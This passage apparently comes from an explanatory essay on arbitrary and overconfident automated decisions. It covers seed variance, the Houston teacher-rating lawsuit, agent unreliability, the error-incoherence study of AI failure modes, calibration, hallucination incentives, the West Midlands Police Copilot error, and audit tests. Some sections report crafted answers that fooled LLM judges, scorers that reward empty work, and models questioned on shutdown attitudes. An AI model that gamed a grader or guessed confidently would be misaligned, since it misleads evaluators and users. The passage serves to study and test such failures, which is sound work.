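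The experiments also cast doubt on some reports of discrimination. Individual models often had very different error rates for different groups, but the gap varied from model to model and nearly vanished in almost every task when averaged over many models. Researchers who train only a few models can therefore mistake chance differences for systematic unfairness, or miss real unfairness. But reducing variance did not always narrow the gap. On the New York mortgage data, abstaining cut the false-negative rate from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for other applicants, but the difference between the groups grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

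### How equally accurate models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about the same person. Suppose each is right about 90 of 100 loan applicants. If they make their ten mistakes on different people, they disagree about 20 applicants. Their accuracy doesn't reveal this disagreement because it depends only on the number of mistakes, regardless of which applicants are affected.

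Models trained with different random seeds are most likely to disagree about an applicant when the evidence is balanced. Suppose the training data contain 20 past borrowers who closely resemble her, and ten of them repaid. If the seed determines which records are sampled for training, one sample may include more of those who repaid, leading the model to approve her, while another may include more of those who did not, leading the model to reject her. Either decision would be right for about half the people like her, so testing the models for accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer one.

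Language models show the same effect. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bui and colleagues (2025) that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 70% of individual predictions when only the seed differs. Two models that are each right in a share a of cases must both be right, and therefore agree, in at least 2a − 1 of them. They can disagree on 70% only if their accuracy is 65% or less, so the figure must come from a hard task. Models that are right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases.

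### The Houston teacher ratings

In the early 2010s, the Houston school district began using a statistical score called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated each teacher's score by comparing their pupils' progress in standardised tests with that of other pupils. A score of this kind depends on a sample, the pupils who happen to be in the class that year, rather than on a random seed.

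Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that pupils' progress varies with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unconnected with the teacher. In a class of 25, the average then varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2 points. If the real differences between teachers also have a standard deviation of 2 points, half of the variance in teachers' scores is due to chance. An exactly average teacher has about a 12% chance of scoring in the bottom fifth in any one year, and a 46% chance of doing so at least once in five years.

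Houston's teachers and their union sued. In May 2017 a federal court ruled that their due process claim could go to trial, because the company kept its formulas and software secret and teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. According to the ruling, correcting a mistake in one teacher's data meant recalculating the scores for the whole district, which could change everybody else's score. The district gave this as a reason for not making such corrections, so a teacher's rating could depend on uncorrected errors in other teachers' data.

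The point that helped the teachers in court was that they could not reproduce the calculation. The court did not hold that the scores were too inaccurate to use. It also rejected the teachers' separate argument that the system was irrational, because the constitutional standard on that point is very lenient and requires only a loose connection with teaching quality. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that they could not independently verify.

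### Asking a finished model again

A language model may reverse a judgment within minutes, whereas Houston's scores stayed fixed once the company had calculated them. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models on 500 questions distilled from real court cases, each asking which side should win. Even at a temperature of zero, the models sometimes picked different sides when asked exactly the same question again.

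The effect is easy to measure in agents, because each run of a task either succeeds or fails. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer with the help of GPT-5. In ten attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but every time on only about 36%, so its results were mixed on about 42%. The unreliability was concentrated in certain tasks. If the agent had been equally reliable on all of them, a 36% chance of ten successes in a row would imply a success rate of about 90% per attempt, and it would have failed all ten attempts on practically none of the tasks, rather than on about 22%.

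In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions. They excluded runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed server, and sorted the rest into pass, partial success and fail. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed category between runs. Five runs can easily miss an instability, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five. However, a score near the border between two categories can cross it even when the work barely changes.

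Better models do not seem to have solved the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Reliability in their study includes several other qualities, such as coping with a reworded request. For consistency of outcome they use

(2p − 1)²

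averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 for a task that the agent always or never solves, 0.64 for one that it solves 90% of the time, and 0 for one that it solves half of the time. This is self-consistency on a different scale, since (2p − 1)² equals twice the self-consistency minus 1, with repeated runs taking the place of retrained models. An agent that always fails gets full marks, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

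### How error-incoherence changes with reasoning

Hägele and colleagues asked what share of a language model's errors comes from variance. They were interested in how very capable AI systems might fail. A system could consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, which would show up as bias, or it could act so erratically that its failures serve no goal at all, which would show up as variance. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error:

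error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (squared bias + variance)

It is 0 if every error recurs and 1 if the errors cancel out on average. It is 0 for the steady program above, 1 for the scattered one, and 0.64 for the mixed one.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they combined ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt with three answers for each set. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks were these:

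| Task | What counts as the right result |
|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU, multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge | The correct option |
| SWE-bench, repairs to real software | Every automatic test of the program passes |
| Questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it minds being switched off | The option labelled as safe |
| Imitating an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a function | The lowest point |

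In one of the most variable examples, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer and, in the software task, where they took more actions. This held for all the models, although o4-mini started from a higher level and o3-mini's error-incoherence rose more steeply.

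Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest group, though the results were noisy. The Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on the general-knowledge test, but the Llama 3 models did not show the rise. In the optimiser task, the networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and the larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. These networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

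The researchers used 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question to form averages of up to 32 answers. As the algebra predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For the mixed program, averaging four answers would reduce the variance from 64 to 16, the error from 100 to 52, and error-incoherence from 64% to 31%. Averaging suits exam questions better than work in the world, where an action such as deleting a database cannot be averaged with others.

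### Objections to the name and the trend

The original version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called error-incoherence just "incoherence", and the abstract on the ICLR conference website still does. Critics correctly objected that this name suggests a confused or ineffective system, when the measure only describes how much of the error comes from variance. Suppose developers improve the mixed program until its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9. Its error falls by 90%, from 100 to 10, but its error-incoherence rises from 64% to 90%.

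Error-incoherence is also a poor guide to whether a decision depends on the facts. The clinic that always goes to district 4 scores 0 because it makes the same choice every day, and the daily lottery among ten districts scores 50% when measured by squared errors, but both rules ignore need. A high score does not always indicate a fault either, since good poker players deliberately vary their play.

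Hägele and colleagues have since changed the term to "error-incoherence", and in a revised summary they stress that they measure the type of error separately from how often it occurs. They still consider the results some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. Their tasks are a narrow basis for this, since each had a clear right answer, and the researchers expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model on a badly chosen goal.

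The other main objection is that the trend may only reflect difficulty. Models reason longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them, and those mistakes may be more scattered. This is plausible, but it is not true by definition. If a model passes a software test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore p, which is close to zero on a test the model nearly always fails. Difficulty raises error-incoherence only if it turns reliable successes into occasional failures, and lowers it if it produces reliable failures.

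Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty directly. They split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning for that question, so both halves contained the same questions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning. In an extreme case, a model might always be right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest when its reasoning is short, but be right half of the time on every question when its reasoning is long. Its accuracy would be 50% either way, but its error-incoherence would be 0 with short reasoning and 50% with long reasoning.

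This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the long-reasoning group just contains harder questions, but it does not show that long reasoning causes the scatter. For many questions, perhaps only one or two answers have a short plausible argument, while a long argument can support almost any answer. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. Or a model may reason at length because it is already split between options.

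Another result in the paper favours the second of these explanations. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, so that they thought longer about everything, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence should have risen if long reasoning itself scattered the answers. Under either explanation, an unusually long run is a reason to check the answer.

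A third criticism, in the essay *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, is that the measure mixes different faults. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, never look for information it could have found in one step, or weigh everything and still choose badly. According to the essay, the first fault probably explains most of the trend, which could be tested by putting the forgotten information back just before the decision and seeing whether the error disappears. The essay offers no data. The other two faults might also recur on every run, in which case they would count as bias.

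The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. Newer studies have mostly measured related things. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent tried to improve on published AI research and beat the existing baseline in only 1 of 15 runs. The paper likens the large differences between its runs to Hägele and colleagues' finding. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probability estimates fit together as the laws of probability require. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but within each model the length of the reasoning had no clear relation to coherence. This is a different sense of coherence, because a model could give the same inconsistent probabilities every time. It is still unknown whether the rise in error-incoherence holds for the strongest current models.

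### Noisy humans and rules used everywhere

Human decisions are inconsistent too. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes underwriters at an insurance company who independently priced the same cases, with a typical difference of 55% between two underwriters. A program whose decisions vary somewhat with the random seed may still be a great improvement on such a process. Its variance is also much easier to measure, because developers can retrain it many times and compare the results, whereas a person may remember a case when judging it again. But a comparison between the program and people has to use the same cases and count the same mistakes. Even a favorable result doesn't justify leaving in variance that a few more training runs would reveal.

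The second reply is that consistency can itself do harm. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) raises this worry about many lenders using the same tool, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a million creditworthy people each apply to ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. If all ten use the same model, 100,000 people get no loan anywhere. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in ten billion, so almost certainly everyone gets at least one offer. Both cases produce a million wrong rejections. Judged by how many people are rejected everywhere, ten lenders whose models differ only in their random seeds would treat applicants better than ten lenders that all use the most stable model on the market.

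Buying systems from different suppliers may not make their mistakes independent. Hägele and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that larger language models tend to make the same errors even when different companies developed them. The argument also depends on people being able to apply elsewhere. A person can usually claim a disability benefit from only one agency, and if that agency's rule varied with the seed, the mistakes would affect different people, but none of them would get a second chance.

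## Why meaningless outputs look confident

A program whose decisions no longer depend on the facts would do less harm if it also reported low confidence. Many programs attach a probability to each decision, and language models can express uncertainty in words. But a program computes its confidence from the same inputs as the decision. If the clerk for district 7 is off sick and Tuesday's spreadsheet is identical to Friday's, the dispatch program will report the same confidence on both days.

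### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, testers sort a program's past outputs by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. Here are invented results for 1,000 judgments on whether a district needed the mobile clinic:

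| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right | Frequency of being right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 400 | 300 | 75% | 15 points |

The program is overconfident, most of all when it is nearly certain. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe a popular summary of such a table, the *expected calibration error*. It is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the outputs:

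0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 9.4 percentage points

A system can have a low calibration error even if its outputs don't depend on the facts. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance every day. As Ovadia and colleagues point out, forecasts of this kind are perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero, but they differ in their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better, and the first forecaster scores 0.21 while the second scores 0.09.

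Calibrated confidence would still expose many arbitrary decisions. If all ten districts are equally likely to have the greatest need, a calibrated lottery would report 10% confidence in its pick, which would show that the pick was a guess. But calibration against one outcome doesn't make a forecast reliable for another. The health algorithm's forecasts could have been perfectly calibrated for cost and still misleading about illness. When developers reward a model for giving answers that match its other answers, its confidence rises whether or not those answers are right.

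### Certainty far from the training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It usually calculates a score for each category and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*. If category k has the score f_k, its probability is

e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r), summed over all categories r

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two categories, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%.

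Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this lead can grow without supporting evidence. A *ReLU* is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the inputs.

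Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a larger and larger factor moves it along a straight path. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one cannot return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the leading category's score grows relative to the others at a constant rate, and its probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two categories' scores have identical slopes in that last region.

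Suppose the dispatch program learned from districts with 0 to 40 calls a day, and that the lead of "visit" over "no visit" is 0.1 times the number of calls, minus 2:

| Calls recorded | Lead | Confidence in "visit" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 1 | 73% |
| 40 | 2 | 88% |
| 80 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 200 | 18 | 99.999998% |

If a fault in the phone system logs every call ten times, a district with 20 real calls appears to have 200. The program should report low confidence for this district, but it reports near certainty. A clerk would suspect the phones, but the formula doesn't account for how unusual 200 calls are.

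The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not strictly apply to photographs, and Hein and colleagues tested those by experiment. One of their networks sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and lorries, with an error rate of about 9%. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new photographs of the same kind and 82.5% on images of random noise. When the researchers scaled up random images beyond the normal range, confidence reached 99.9% at a median factor of 8.1. The effect varies between networks, and one trained on handwritten digits averaged only 46.3% confidence on noise.

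A standard correction, *temperature scaling*, divides all scores by a constant that calibrates the program on test data. This only postpones the problem, since halving the dispatch program's lead at 200 calls still leaves its confidence at 99.99%. Hein and colleagues had more success when they included noise in the training and penalised confident answers to it. The best version's confidence on noise fell to 10%, which is right for a guess among ten categories. But its confidence was still 74.5% on photographs from a different collection, which look much more like the training data than noise does.

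### Confidence under drift

Drift seldom produces inputs as strange as random noise. To study milder changes, Ovadia and colleagues distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. With every method they tried, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. For an ordinary network trained on the same ten categories, the expected calibration error was above 12.7 points in half the distorted sets and above 28.8 points in a quarter of them.

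Temperature scaling reduced these two figures to 4.9 and 18.0 points. Averaging the predictions of ten networks, each trained from a different random start, reduced them to 3.7 and 11.0, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Averaging probably helps because the networks disagree more about unfamiliar images, which lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction. Differences between random seeds, which are a nuisance when a lender trains a single model, can therefore help identify unfamiliar images.

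Newer image models are less prone to overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models tend to be underconfident on familiar images and remain fairly well calibrated on heavily distorted ones, where older models' calibration gets much worse. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found that classifiers adapted from foundation models (large models trained on broad collections of data) were substantially better calibrated.

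The improvement varies between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared general-purpose image models with models pretrained on satellite data. The satellite models had the larger calibration error in all 15 combinations of distortion type and severity, and they erred towards overconfidence. The study did not establish whether the pretraining was the cause.

Unlike distorting a photograph, which changes only the input, concept drift changes the right answer for a given input. It can therefore make a program overconfident even if the program is good at recognising unusual inputs. After the switch to the booking app, a program calibrated on the old callers would still estimate a typical caller's chance of being ill at 30%, when the true figure was 17%.

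### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A model can give a meaningless answer that looks confident even if its internal probabilities are reasonable. If it has no information about somebody's birthday, the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. But the model writes its answer by picking one date at random according to those probabilities, so the reader sees a single date, stated as plainly as a famous person's birthday would be.

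Kalai and colleagues prove that errors like this result naturally from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text, but then it would no longer be calibrated in the paper's sense.

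Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Say a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

When the penalty c for a wrong answer is zero, guessing has a positive expected score for any probability p of being right above zero, so a wild guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. Answering then raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while a model with a 60% chance loses an average of 0.6.

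Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others:

| Behaviour when unsure | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to choose between models will favour the one that guesses. This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from grading.

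Human preferences may have a similar effect. The 2025 review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their ratings will then give higher scores to answers that sound confident, so tone becomes a proxy for correctness.

The evidence on how well language models can judge their own answers is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

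Models' stated confidence was much less accurate on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of very difficult questions. The models in the original tests answered fewer than 15% correctly, and their calibration errors were above 70%. However, the organisers had kept only questions that leading models got wrong, which makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. All these models are also old, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

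### How readers respond to confident answers

Even specialists can follow a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

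Wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When an answer opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and were right more often, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Readers don't get this warning from a model that has learned to guess without hedging.

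### The West Midlands Police case

In October 2025, police in Birmingham cited a football match that never took place in their advice. Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, on 6 November. On 16 October, the city council's Safety Advisory Group decided that visiting fans should get no tickets, the option West Midlands Police preferred. After heavy public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. In a report for this meeting, the police named a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain.

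There was no such match. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. One of his interviewees called the error "an AI hallucination".

The match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report a week later, but other AI output may have contributed. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, examined a letter that the police sent to the group on 10 October. The letter contained questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played in November 2024, and some of these claims came from an AI search. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would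 have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

The police also had reasons that did not come from Copilot. They expected large protests over the war in Gaza, and they had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves. Visiting Legia Warsaw fans had caused serious disorder in the city in 2023. There had also been real violence in Amsterdam, though Cooke concluded that the police overstated the Maccabi fans' part in it.

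Some of the report's errors did not come from software. The report claimed that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river. The only person the Dutch police knew of who had ended up in a canal was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee both concluded that Guildford's force had been subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits an existing belief.

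The invented match had an opponent, a competition and a date, so it looked like an entry copied from a fixture list. Anyone could have disproved it in a minute by checking a real list. The police had an intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report's contents had not gone through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

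Guildford then gave MPs two wrong explanations of the match, first that it came from social media scraping and later that it came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January 2026. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, since the use of Copilot was unauthorised and nobody had told him about it, but criticised him for not finding out. He has since retired. IOPC (2026), the police complaints watchdog for England and Wales, announced in August that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member.

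## Tests that need no correct answers

Testers can find out whether a decision depends on the facts without knowing which decision is right. They change the program's input and see whether its decision changes. Most automated decisions can't be checked against a correct answer when they are made. The West Midlands officers could have checked the invented match against a fixture list, but a lender may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays, and nobody knows at the time which district has the greatest need.

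### Grounds for suspicion

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) discusses when people can reasonably demand an explanation for a decision. One condition is a reason to suspect a mistake, and the paper lists several signs of one. The inputs may be unreliable or inadequate, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon, or a lender never looks at the applicant's credit report. Two apparently identical people may get different decisions, which suggests the decision depended on something unrelated or on chance. Or two very different people may get the same decision, which suggests the decision maker ignored something important.

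None of these signs proves a fault, since two applicants who look identical may differ in ways an observer can't see. But testers can follow up the signs far more thoroughly with a program than with a person, because a person may remember the case. Testers don't need to know how the program works, so its owner can keep its trade secrets. But they need the exact inputs behind the decision, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that AI systems don't store these automatically.

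The main tests are these:

| Test | What testers change | What they hold fixed | Sign of a fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | The input, the program and its settings | The decision changes | Several decisions are equally good |
| Substitution | One input, which gets old, shuffled or random values | All other inputs | The decision stays the same | Another input carries the same information |
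| Irrelevant detail | Something that should not matter, such as the order of the rows | All relevant facts | The decision changes more often than in a replay | The detail carries information after all |
| Empty input | The work being scored, which they replace with a blank | The scoring method | The blank scores about as well as real work | Doing nothing is sometimes right |
| Randomised model | The numbers the model learned in training | The inputs and the method of explanation | The explanation is as good as before | The information was already in the inputs |
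| Drift alarm | Nothing; they compare new inputs with old ones | The program | The inputs differ | The difference does not affect the decisions |

### Replaying a case

A replay test needs enough runs. If a program gives its less common decision on a share q of runs, the probability that n runs all agree is

(1 − q)ⁿ + qⁿ

If a program departs from its usual decision on 10% of runs, ten runs will all agree 35% of the time and thirty runs 4% of the time. Thirty identical decisions are therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 10%. They don't rule out a rate of 1%, at which thirty runs would all agree 74% of the time.

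Holding the input fixed is harder with an agent. If the first run books the school car park for the mobile clinic, the car park is already taken in the second run. Testers have to restore the calendar, files and messages before each run, or they will mistake a reasonable response to a changed situation for instability.

When the decision does change, how much that matters depends on which cases are affected. A dispatch program has a serious fault if it alternates between the neediest district and the healthiest, but alternating between two districts with equal need does no harm.

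A decision that stays the same each time the system is rerun may still be meaningless. A system that always sends the clinic to district 4 passes every replay test, and so does a credit model whose decision on an applicant depended on the random seed used in training.

### Substituting an input

Suppose testers take a copy of the dispatch program and shuffle the call counts among the ten districts, changing nothing else. If the program chooses by call count, it should send the clinic to whichever district now has the highest count. That district will be the original destination in about one shuffle in ten, so the clinic should go there about twice in 20 shuffles. If it goes there all 20 times, the call counts did not affect the program's choice that morning.

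Replacing a column's values with random ones shows whether the column affects the program's output, but it can produce impossible cases, such as a village with more calls than residents. The program's response to such cases is a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones. Shuffling the column's existing values keeps each number realistic, although it can still create odd combinations with other columns.

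Running the program on old values tests whether its decision depends on recent information. If last month's figures nearly always give the same destination as this morning's, the program may be failing to read the new figures, or district 4 may simply have had the greatest need all month. To find out which, the testers can add a large invented outbreak in district 7 to a test copy of the spreadsheet. A working program should then send the clinic there.

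An unchanged decision can also have a harmless cause. If nurses' reports and calls reflect the same outbreak, the program can lose either column and still find the right district. Testers should therefore also replace related columns together.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, used substitution to test an automatic scorer. In their benchmark, an agent collects trade records from a simulated service that often fails, removes duplicates, and submits the records with a report on its work. A correct set of records scored 0.987. When the researchers replaced it with invented records and a matching report, the score stayed the same. When they kept the correct records but made the report contradict them, the score fell by 0.398. The scorer was grading the report without checking whether the records were true.

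Substituting the language model exposed a second fault. Kimi and Claude, two models from different companies, both averaged 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, because the software around the model was making all the important decisions, such as when to retry a failed request. Zhang and colleagues then left these decisions to the model and scored the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting the scorer alone left every model tied, because the surrounding software still made the decisions. The audit covered one stylised benchmark, but it shows why testers may need to substitute more than one part of a system.

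### Changing details that should not matter

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest checking whether race influenced a loan decision by resubmitting the application with only the race changed. Testers should first resubmit the original application several times without changes. If its outcome changes in 10% of those runs, a change in 10% of the altered applications is no evidence that race mattered.

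The order of two answers should not matter either. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a GPT-4 judge comparing two answers often favours the one it reads first. A user can test for this by swapping the answers and asking again. If the judge now prefers the other answer, its verdict depended on the order.

A program can pass this kind of test and still treat groups differently. The health algorithm that predicted cost did not use race as an input, so testers had no entry to change, yet its scores underestimated the needs of Black patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a program can infer traits such as age or gender from a person's shopping records or use of health care. The test is difficult even to set up with photographs, because testers need a second face that differs from the first only in gender.

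### Giving the scorer nothing

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers of other language models. Zheng and colleagues tested three of them with "null models", programs that give the same irrelevant answer to every question. The judge was GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Plain constant answers, including several that asked for a high mark or praised themselves, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions. But when the researchers crafted a constant answer to confuse the judge, it beat the best verified models of the time on all three benchmarks:

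| Benchmark | Crafted constant answer | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

This judge would have passed a simple empty-input test. Such a test finds scorers that reward empty work by accident, but it provides little evidence of how they handle deliberate cheating.

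Some newer judges accept blank answers much less often. Zhao and colleagues gave judges a question, a reference answer and a blank response. On two sets of general questions, GPT-4o accepted the blank 9.4% and 25.5% of the time. The figures were 0.3% and 0.1% for o1, and 0.0% and 3.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But o1 still accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer 10.8% of the time on the second set. None of these responses was as elaborate as Zheng and colleagues' crafted answer, and the judges are from 2024 and 2025. The results therefore don't show how well the judges of late 2026 would resist a determined attempt to cheat.

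Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in Zhao and colleagues' failed training run, accepted a blank 49.7% and 57.2% of the time on the same two sets. Even the simple test could have revealed this weakness in an afternoon, before training began, and might have prevented the failed run.

Scorers that use fixed rules also fail this test. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes agents that move database code from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL. One measure compared the behaviour of the old and new code and treated two empty results as a perfect match. Since the original code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 cases, an agent could score well by writing nothing. An empty migration beat the real agent on every headline measure published up to then. The paper therefore proposes that a measure f should be used as a headline only if

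f(agent that does nothing) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), for some ε > 0

and that nobody should train or tune a system on a measure that fails this condition.

A blank response may also score well because doing nothing is correct. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some customers ask for refunds they are not entitled to, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It may be reasonable to pass the agent on each of those tasks, but an airline score of 40% would be hardly better than the score for doing nothing.

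Testers can also use other kinds of empty work. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from psychology experiments, used a script that pressed random keys, running it ten times on each of ten tasks. Its designers tightened, dropped or replaced four checks that the script had passed too easily. After these changes, the script passed each check in fewer than half of its sessions. In *GroundEval* (2026), an agent without access to the documents it was supposed to consult still earned some marks, largely because the wording of the questions revealed part of the answer.

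### Randomising the model

Explanations of a model's decisions can be as meaningless as the decisions themselves. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. When the classifier answers "bird", a map that highlights the bird's outline looks convincing, but a simple edge detector also highlights the outline, and it uses no information about birds or the classifier.

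Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this:

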